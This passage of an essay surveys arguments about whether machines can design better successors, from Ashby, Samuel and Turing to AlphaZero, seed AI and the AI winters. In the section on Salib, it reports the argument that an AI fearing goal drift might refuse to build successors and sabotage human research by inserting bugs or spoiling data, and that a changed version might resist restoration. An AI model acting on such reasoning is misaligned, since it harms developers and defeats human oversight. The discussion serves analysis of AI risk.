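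Landgrebe and Smith's point about samples is stronger. They imagine a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road, a combination that may not appear anywhere in its training data. Trained systems do often fail in unfamiliar situations, but people can measure how often, and two of the paper's own examples now count against it. One was driving through dense traffic in San Francisco, where Waymo has carried paying passengers in cars without drivers since 2023. The other was a program that could respond spontaneously over a long period as people do, which the paper called an unreachable goal. Millions of people now have long, open-ended conversations with language models. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has mapped, and that language models still make mistakes no person would. But those objections concern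 how reliable the machines are, and the paper had claimed that such machines were impossible.

### Whether a maker can exceed itself

Another objection is that a machine can do only what its designer built it to do, and so can never do more than its designer could. Von Neumann had shown that a machine could build something more complex than itself, but not that the result could be more skilful than its maker. The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby took up this question in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*

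In one sense, people can design something more capable than themselves, because a chess program can beat the person who wrote it by looking further ahead. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) predicted that this could happen. Programs took longer to catch up with strong players. Jaap van den Herik, a computer-chess researcher who had a rating of 2290, told the Benelux AI Newsletter (2021) that he could beat the programs quite easily until the mid-1980s and was level with them until 1988.

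Ashby asked whether a machine could show more design than its designer put in. According to the introduction to a later edition of *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he answered that it could if the designer made it able to use information from its own experience. The extra design comes from the environment.

Ashby's 1956 paper explains how a small contribution from a designer can have a large effect. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, though a medieval engineer might have said that no machine could do more work than the man who operated it. The stoker's muscles only have to move the coal, and burning it supplies the rest of the energy. Ashby thought that selection could work in the same way. Suppose he knows of two plumbers and decides to call Green instead of Brown, which is a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary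 to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat from four boxes of electrical components that affected one another, each with a needle. If the needles were not stable at the centre, the machine changed the connections at random. Otherwise it left them alone. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers. He didn't know in advance which would steady the needles, but the machine kept rejecting combinations on its own until it reached one that did.

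Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, applied a less random method to checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored positions with a formula, as a classical chess program does. Samuel fixed the weight given to the advantage in pieces by hand, so that the learning had a firm reference point. He also chose other features that might matter, such as how freely the pieces could move, but left the program to learn their weights. The program compared the formula's score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead. The second score was usually more reliable, so the program adjusted the other weights to reduce the difference. It also played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed, and when the learning version proved better, the copy was given its weights.

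Samuel reported that, after eight to ten hours of play, the program could learn to play better than he did. He was not an expert, and the program relied on features he had thought of, but its performance refutes the claim that a program can never play better than its author. The program also had no complete theory of the game. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that no checkers player can work through every reply to every reply. Game-playing machines instead use incomplete evaluations, as good human players do.

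Hillis went further and let selection write whole programs. The programs had to sort numbers by comparing pairs and swapping any pair in the wrong order. For four numbers, five comparisons are enough: first with second, third with fourth, first with third, second with fourth, and second with third. Finding a short sequence for a longer list is much harder, but a computer can easily check one by running it on many lists and seeing whether they come out in order. Hillis started with a large population of programs and let the more accurate and efficient ones survive more often. The simulation combined the survivors' instructions to produce new programs, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the programs sorted very efficiently. Hillis wrote the simulation, but he did not understand in detail how the programs worked, and he said he would have had little idea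 how to fix the simulation if it had failed.

A short rule plus selection can therefore produce something that the rule's writer couldn't have specified, but not always in a reasonable time. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 components, each of which could take 100 values. Testing every combination at one a second would take more than 10^1,990 years. If the machine could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day. Selection is practical only when the machine can detect that part of its answer is right. A designer who can't write the answer still has to find a test that detects this partial success.

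### The claim that learning cannot work either

If nobody can write a mind by hand, the obvious alternative is to train one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that this cannot work in practice either. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program under some size limit that behaves at least slightly like a person.

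The standard is very low. For a situation *s*, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show. The program's probability of choosing one from B_s must be at least

|B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The first term is the chance of guessing correctly. The second is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n, the length of the situation's description, increases. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She may also fail on most attempts to find such a program.

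Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this is still intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the length of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough. Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of ones and zeros, each labeled one or zero. It is told that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and it must say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable.

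If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve the puzzle quickly. She would give it the puzzle's examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would have to be true. If repeated attempts failed to beat guessing, the second would almost certainly be true. But nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

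The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds a gap in this argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in the puzzle can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. One such source is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples. Human behaviour is far more orderly, since people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, and the proof would not reach its contradiction. If the method has to work on every source, the proof works, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

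Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it were sound, would rule out learning to label photographs. Every step still follows if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. But networks learned to label those photographs more than a decade ago. They succeeded partly because their architecture gave them an inductive bias suited to images, meaning a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that no possible inductive bias could make that behaviour learnable.

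Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns, because people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that people who do this write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. Leaving the steps out of the data could make the task impossible, but it would also make it artificial. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning can't produce human-like AI, not that he has shown it can.

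Existing language models also seem to meet the standard, since they give suitable replies far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues say that such systems appear human-like only because people don't test them hard enough, and that their errors multiply as situations become more complex. More demanding tests do expose differences from people, but those differences don't show that the systems do no better than chance.

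Even a repaired proof would only be about imitating people, and a successor can be more capable without being more human-like. AlphaZero used no data about human play, so Dr Ingenia's problem never arose.

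## The view that a successor is trained, and that the training is what gets designed

Most arguments against designing a mind are arguments against writing out what it contains. Someone can accept all of them and still think that a machine could deliberately produce a better machine by designing the successor's architecture and training, without having to know how the finished network works.

### Turing's child machine

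Turing (1950) reached this view by estimating how long it would take to program a mind by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 60 people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in 50 years if they discarded none of their work.

Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind, instead of an adult's, and then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because the experimenter doesn't have to rely on random mutations. He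 reasoned that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

In Turing's account, the experimenter deliberately designs a learner, choosing each change for a reason. Nothing in the account requires the experimenter to be human.

Turing saw that a pupil taught by reward and punishment receives very little information each time. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted a second channel, such as a simple language in which the teacher could give orders. Modern training eases the problem by giving the network more information at each step. When a network learns to predict text, the text supplies the right answer at every word, and the training program calculates a separate correction for every weight.

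He also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing had little evidence that training a child machine would work. He had taught one a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His hope that a child's mind contains little mechanism was a guess, and he left open the option of building a complete system of logic into the machine.

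### From neural circuitry to AI-generating algorithms

In his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built from "vast artificial neural circuitry". He suggested that each artificial neuron might carry a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and that learning would sharpen the tuning between them, much as training now changes weights. He thought the designer wouldn't need a detailed theory of meaning. If the designer chose the parameters well and connected the machine properly to its inputs and outputs, the network would largely handle meaning itself. People would then teach the machine as they would a child.

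Good thought that builders needed theory. He wrote that they needed to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, and much of his paper sets out a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use, so the later machines might not be trained at all.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, carried the idea further in *AI-GAs* (2019) by proposing that an algorithm should learn how to build the learner. In the usual approach, which he describes as manual, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody eventually has to fit them together. His "very partial" list includes more than 50 possible blocks, from types of memory to planning methods. Combining dozens of them would be extremely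 hard, because a block that works well with some of the others may work badly with the rest.

An AI-generating algorithm would find as many of the blocks as possible automatically. Clune divides the work into three parts:

- **Architectures.** A search program proposes plans for networks, trains them and keeps the ones that learn well. When he wrote, a plan found this way held the best result on the ImageNet photographs, which many researchers had spent years trying to improve by hand.
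- **Learning rules.** An outer loop of training adjusts a learner so that it learns new tasks faster in an inner loop. One method looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough. Clune's group used this kind of nested training to help a network learn 600 tasks in sequence, when networks normally overwrite old skills as they acquire new ones.
- **Environments.** A program invents the tasks and decides their order, as a school does with its curriculum. Clune considers this the hardest part. Self-play supplies a Go program with better and better opponents, but no amount of it will produce a system that can drive or write poetry, because the program's whole world is still a Go board.

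Like Chalmers, Clune argues from the fact that evolution produced human minds, though he concedes that it needed an unfathomable amount of computation. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and neither has clearly done better since. The leading language models use an architecture that people designed in 2017, and people chose most of the steps in their training. But these models have acquired some of the abilities on Clune's list, such as planning, at least partly from general training.

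Clune's approach leaves less to design, because it relies on random search, while Turing's experimenter looks for the cause of a weakness. But a capable AI system could take the experimenter's place, and a small demonstration suggests how. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. He gave it no real detail about how to proceed. It trained a small model without further help, and when he asked for a better one, it tested a range of changes, apparently with some success.

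The new model was far less capable than the system that made it, and Conitzer attributes this largely to the small amount of computation available. The demonstration shows that an AI system can plan and carry out a training run. It is harder to say whether the system could find a better method than the one that produced it, though Conitzer suggests that a few key improvements might be enough for a system with far more compute.

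### Why a network cannot rewrite itself line by line

Before neural networks became dominant, people who wrote about recursive self-improvement (RSI) often imagined a "seed AI", a modestly capable program that improves by rewriting its own source code. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement". He distinguishes it from self-modification, as when a virus scrambles its code to avoid detection without getting any better, and from programs that improve by tuning their own settings but keep the same basic method. A seed AI would replace its method several times, and each version would be better than the last at finding a replacement.

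A program that can rewrite its own code won't necessarily keep improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If it were applied to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second. After a few more rounds it would stop improving, because it applies the same tricks each time and soon has nothing left to use them on. To go further, a program needs new ideas. It could search through all possible programs for one that it can prove is better, but this would take far too long. Or it could be competent enough at science to engineer and test its own replacement. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that recursively improved itself, and he called it an open problem whether any system could intentionally invent a more capable one.

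Seed AI makes the most sense for programs like the classical chess programs. A programmer, or the program itself, can find the line that sets a knight's value at three points and change it to three and a quarter, and the meaning of the change is clear. AlphaZero's network has no such line. Its knowledge of knights is spread over many weights, which also affect how it evaluates positions where knights hardly matter.

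A program can easily overwrite any number in the file that holds its weights, but knowing which numbers to change is hard. Today's AIs understand their own "mess of weights" no better than people understand their own neurons, according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers have made some narrow edits, such as changing the city in which a language model places the Eiffel Tower, but nobody knows how to improve a model's judgment this way.

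Training avoids the problem because it adjusts each weight without anyone having to know what the weight does. The code an AI could usefully rewrite is therefore the training program, which is short compared with the weights and readable because people wrote it. This is an indirect form of seed AI, since the new code improves nothing until somebody uses it to train a network. Yudkowsky and Soares think the obstacle may be temporary, because a smarter AI might learn to read and edit its weights, or work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI.

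### Better designs, better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues identify three ways AI systems could improve later ones, and compare these ways to genetic evolution, culture and cooperation in humans.

Their genetic route is better design, including architectures, training methods and chips. This route is the closest to what Good and Turing had in mind. People can barely change their own genes, whereas an AI system can edit its design files quickly, so this route could matter much more for AI than it has in recent human history. Early examples include programs that search for network architectures and AI tools that help engineers design chips.

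The cultural route is better data. A proof, a software tool or a set of notes can save a later system from repeating the work, because the system can look it up or its developers can include it in the training data. This improvement doesn't have to be deliberate. If a language model writes a useful program for a customer and the program ends up in the next model's training data, the older model has helped improve its successor without designing it.

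AlphaZero improved in this way, using data it made itself, while its design stayed fixed. Suppose that in a practice game its network gives a quiet knight move a 50 per cent chance and a queen sacrifice only 5 per cent. The rest of the loop works like this:

1. The program looks ahead along one line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It uses the network to estimate who is winning there and adds the estimate to its averages for the moves along the line.
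2. It repeats this 800 times. It mostly tries the knight move at first, but the few lines that begin with the sacrifice turn out well, so it tries the sacrifice more often.
3. It counts the lines. If 600 of the 800 began with the sacrifice, the search has given that move 75 per cent.
4. It chooses a move using these counts and carries on in the same way to the end of the game. It stores every position along with its counts and the final result.
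5. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the sacrifice something closer to 75 per cent straight away, and so that its estimate of who is winning is closer to the actual result.

The last step is called distillation because it turns the result of a long search into an immediate response. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from a better guess and can use more of its 800 lines to examine what happens after the sacrifice.

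The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network on its own first guesses would mostly reinforce what it already did. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving or even get worse. They suggest that developers could avoid this by having a language model spend extra computation on a problem, as AlphaZero does when it searches, and then training the next model on the improved answers. They think it plausible that this is already happening. The method is harder to apply to language models than to chess, where the rules determine who won.

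The remaining route is division of labour. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every physics book available. Specialised AI systems might likewise free up resources that could support a larger group with more specialists. The evidence for this is thin so far. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's AI systems is often superficial, for instance when copies of one model receive different instructions, and that much of the gain comes from working in parallel. Division of labour would also improve the group without necessarily making any single system more capable.

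### Would a machine build a successor it cannot predict?

The designer of a training method decides how a successor will learn, but not everything it will learn, so the successor may come to pursue something its maker did not intend. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a machine able to build a better one would recognise this danger and usually decide against building it. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, so his argument does not require machines to have feelings.

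He imagines a machine trained to make paper clips that is considering whether to build a more capable one. If it tells the new machine to collect steel, the new machine may take apart the old one for its metal. If it trains the new machine to make as many clips of its own as possible, the two will compete for supplies. It could instead give both machines a shared objective, so that they always receive the same score.

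Salib argues that even this would fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system ends up pursuing something that was only correlated with a high score during training. The old machine learned to make clips by bending metal, and may now care about bending. The new one may discover that casting is quicker and come to care about casting. The new machine would score higher on the shared objective, but the old one would regard a world full of cast clips as a disaster.

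Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI in a virtual world to open chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. This was a simple system in a game, so the experiment shows that the problem is real but not how common it would be in more capable systems.

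An AI can't simply copy its real goals into its successor, because they are spread across weights that it can't interpret. It faces much the same problem as its human makers did.

From this, Salib predicts that progress will pause when AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the machines can influence it. Most people can understand the danger of a machine with the wrong goals, only a few can advance AI, and nobody knows how to give a more capable system exactly the goals they choose, which is the problem of alignment. He expects the order of difficulty to be the same for machines. A machine that could improve AI would already understand the danger, and would wait until it had solved alignment. It might even sabotage human research, by adding bugs to code or spoiling data, to stop people from building the successor.

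Good believed that a machine unwilling to build its own replacement could still upgrade its equipment. Salib would agree only in part. He thinks faster hardware is a relatively safe improvement for the machine, though making it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. But a machine that retrains itself may end up with different goals, even if it is trying to keep its present ones. Even exact copies could be rivals, if each copy's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself.

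A machine has more cautious options than Salib's argument suggests. It could give itself a search engine, run copies that shut down after each task, or retrain itself a little at a time and test the result. None of these is entirely safe, since the machine's goals might drift too slowly for the tests to detect, and a version with new goals might resist being restored to the old one. But a machine might get quite far this way, and each improvement could make it better at checking the next. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that benefit, so the disagreement is about whether the risk outweighs it.

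A bigger gap in Salib's case is that the machine may not get to decide whether a successor is built. Companies already use AI systems to speed up AI research, and a company whose system refused could retrain it or use another. If many systems could do the work, the successor would probably come from one that saw no danger or wrongly believed it had solved the problem. Salib replies that machines may be better than people at cooperating, because identical copies can predict each other's choices and others might reveal their code. He also excludes tools that aren't aware of their own goals, which people could use to improve AI without any machine's agreement. Even a machine with good reasons to refuse might be able to design a better one.

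Conitzer analyses a similar choice made by companies or countries. Each of two parties decides whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting one is worth 1 to the party that does so, and each process causes an expected damage of *r* to both parties. If the damage adds up, the results for one party are:

| Damage per process | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
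|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When *r* is 1/4, both parties start and both benefit. When it is 3/2, neither has any reason to start. The case in between is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had.

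Two processes may not do twice the damage of one, because a second catastrophe can't destroy what the first has already destroyed. If *r* is 3/2 and two processes do no more harm than one, both parties lose 1/2 when both start. A party that expects the other to start should start too, since it would lose 3/2 by holding back. A party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, but both would be better off if neither did. He thinks this game fits the argument that someone else will start the process anyway better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. He also thinks the parties ought to be able to agree not to start. Salib had suggested in a footnote that AI development might be this kind of game.

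All of this depends on the size of *r*, and Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate it. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes, with some picturing a more powerful version of today's AI and others an AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. The most extreme possibility was an AI whose thinking people couldn't understand. If it asked us for guidance, that might be like a family asking its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

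## What happened in the AI winters

People on both sides of the argument about design cite the record of hand-built AI. In the usual account, researchers promised too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and lost their funding each time. Historians dispute part of this. One of the machines that fell out of favour was also an early network that was trained rather than built by hand.

### Machine translation

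In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Its makers said translation could become practical within about five years. American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet scientific papers, so they paid for more research.

A dictionary and a grammar turned out not to be enough for machine translation. In *CYC* (1995), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat gives the example of "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". The first pen is probably an enclosure and the second is probably for writing. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program can choose the right translation of "pen" only if it has information about the rough sizes of boxes and pens. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used almost the same sentence in 1960,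 and thought nobody could give a program all the facts of this kind it would need.

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to review progress in machine translation. In 1966 it concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that American funding for machine translation then dried up.

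### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built his Mark I Perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US military. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, as Haigh describes in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The machine learned its weights through training, but Rosenblatt claimed much more for it. *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* in IEEE Spectrum quotes him telling the *New York Times* in 1958 that it would be the first device to think as the human brain does.

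In 1969, Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published a book showing that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise a very limited range of patterns. The standard example is a task called XOR, which Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, also cites. Suppose a perceptron has to switch on when exactly one of two lamps is lit. It counts a lit lamp as 1 and a dark one as 0, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. If the weights are *a* and *b*, the task requires:

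- neither lamp lit: 0 ≤ *t*
- only the first lit: *a* > *t*
- only the second lit: *b* > *t*
- both lit: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as big as *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so there are no right weights for training to find.

Adding a middle layer solves the problem. One unit in that layer switches on when at least one lamp is lit, another switches on when both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. But researchers had no widely known way to train the weights in a middle layer until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method called back-propagation.

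Neural networks lost their standing gradually, and not because of any single funding decision. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Minsky and the other leaders of the big American AI laboratories favoured symbolic AI, and their students wrote the textbooks. In a popular 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no learning program that started from a random network had achieved any success. Some researchers carried on in engineering departments, where they called their work pattern recognition.

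### The Lighthill report and the combinatorial explosion

Symbolic AI researchers had also made promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations. Many of the programs behind this optimism searched through possible sequences of steps for one that reached a goal, which is practical only when the sequences are short.

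Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, and its computer checks a million plans a second:

| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | nearly 3 hours |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster would allow only three more steps in the same time. In the 1970s, researchers also found that many of the central problems in AI were NP-complete or worse, which means nobody knows a method for solving them that stays fast as they get bigger.

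One response was to limit programs to small, simulated worlds. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1971) answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and could handle requests as complicated as finding a block bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. Researchers hoped to extend its methods to ordinary language but never succeeded. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even with blocks.

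In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on the state of AI to Britain's Science Research Council, and gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason for the field's disappointments. He supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would join the two. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre.

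### Whether there was a first winter

On the standard account, Lighthill's report destroyed British support for AI and made American funders more sceptical, which brought on the first AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980. Senator and IEEE Spectrum both include a 1970s winter in their histories.

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, usually placed in the 1970s, never happened. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American professional society, grew from 1,241 when Lighthill reported in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. These should have been the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

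He also doubts that Lighthill had much influence in the United States. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and AI was not its target. Until then, ARPA had given a few laboratories large sums with little formal review. Researchers at those laboratories felt the change most, and they and their students later wrote most of the memoirs.

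Membership figures measure interest in AI, not funding. The leading laboratories could well have lost money while thousands of people elsewhere took up the subject, and Haigh allows that these laboratories may have suffered. His evidence is therefore good against a general collapse in the 1970s, but weaker against funding cuts to the best-known projects. Nobody seriously disputes the later winter, which Haigh puts at two decades, longer than most writers do.

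### Expert systems and XCON

By the late 1970s, many researchers had decided that programs needed more knowledge, not just better search. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford applied this idea to narrow professional tasks. His group's programs included Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Programs of this kind, called expert systems, combine a set of if-then rules with an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules.

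People called knowledge engineers wrote the rules. Another of Haigh's articles, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in *Communications of the ACM*, describes their method. The engineer interviewed an expert, turned the answers into draft rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the chain of rules to its source and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

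The best-known success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out how to assemble it. A simplified rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive and the cabinet has no room for it, add another cabinet". The first release had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

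DEC had hoped to depend less on scarce experts, but it needed new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, so the systems were still a bargain if DEC's savings figure was right. Few other companies had a task that valuable, and few could find the staff because the boom had made AI specialists expensive.

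This also hurt the companies that sold expert-system software. According to Senator, estimates typically put commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Many firms sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules. Writing the rules accounted for most of the cost of an expert system, so a customer who bought a shell still had nearly all the work to do. Some systems also automated too small a part of a job. A program that diagnosed patients well saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is only a small part of their work.

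### The Fifth Generation and the second winter

In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build parallel computers that would reason by logic and that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the American government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain, which had supposedly given up on AI after the Lighthill report, started the Alvey computing programme. In the United States, DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

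A year later Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who would go on to question Chalmers's extendible methods, gave a warning to a conference panel. In his worst case, the self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation would fail, the start-ups would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

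Much of this came true within a few years. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the agency's leaders moved money from AI to high-performance computers for numerical work. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed. Japan's engineers built working parallel computers, but not the conversational machines that had alarmed Feigenbaum.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed at about the same time. Lisp was the main programming language of AI, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers, so their makers could fund faster development, and they soon did the same work for less money. This was a failure of the hardware business, and it would have happened even if expert systems had worked well.

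Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. Many of the methods survived under other names. Companies kept writing rules for their software but called them "business logic", and makers of database software added rule processing to their products.

### Brittleness and the labour of writing rules

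Two technical problems recur in these episodes. One is brittleness, meaning that a system fails, often badly, in situations its builders didn't foresee. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of Lenat's work, gives the example of a program with many rules about skin diseases. The rules are useful only for patients, but the program can't detect when it has been given something else. If someone typed in the reddish-brown spots on an old car, it would look for a skin disease, because it lacks the common knowledge that metal rusts and cars don't get sick.

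The other problem is getting knowledge out of experts. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), Lenat called this the bottleneck in building expert systems. Experts can't always say what they know, as Dreyfus had argued, and somebody has to turn what they do say into rules that work together.

Each problem makes the other worse. The obvious way to fix brittleness is to add rules for the missing cases, which requires more interviews, testing and maintenance. This is why a program that could find its own rules seemed attractive, and Lenat had already tried to build one.

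### AM, a program that invented concepts

Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford doctorate, was meant to imitate how mathematicians invent new concepts. It had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and began with simple ideas about sets. It kept an agenda of tasks such as "find examples of this concept", each with reasons for doing it, and worked on whichever looked most promising.

AM stored each concept's definition as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that everything in it was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places to get the test for a list of lists. It would then treat this as a new concept, look for examples and rate how interesting it was. In this way it went from sets to arithmetic.

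AM eventually slowed down. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute its limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Rules that were useful for sets were less useful for numbers, and AM could not write better ones. Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that the program had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

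Lenat came to think that AM's success had also depended on luck. Its early definitions were so short, and Lisp so close to mathematics, that a small change to the code often produced another sensible mathematical idea. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes rarely produced anything useful.

### EURISKO, a program that changed its own heuristics

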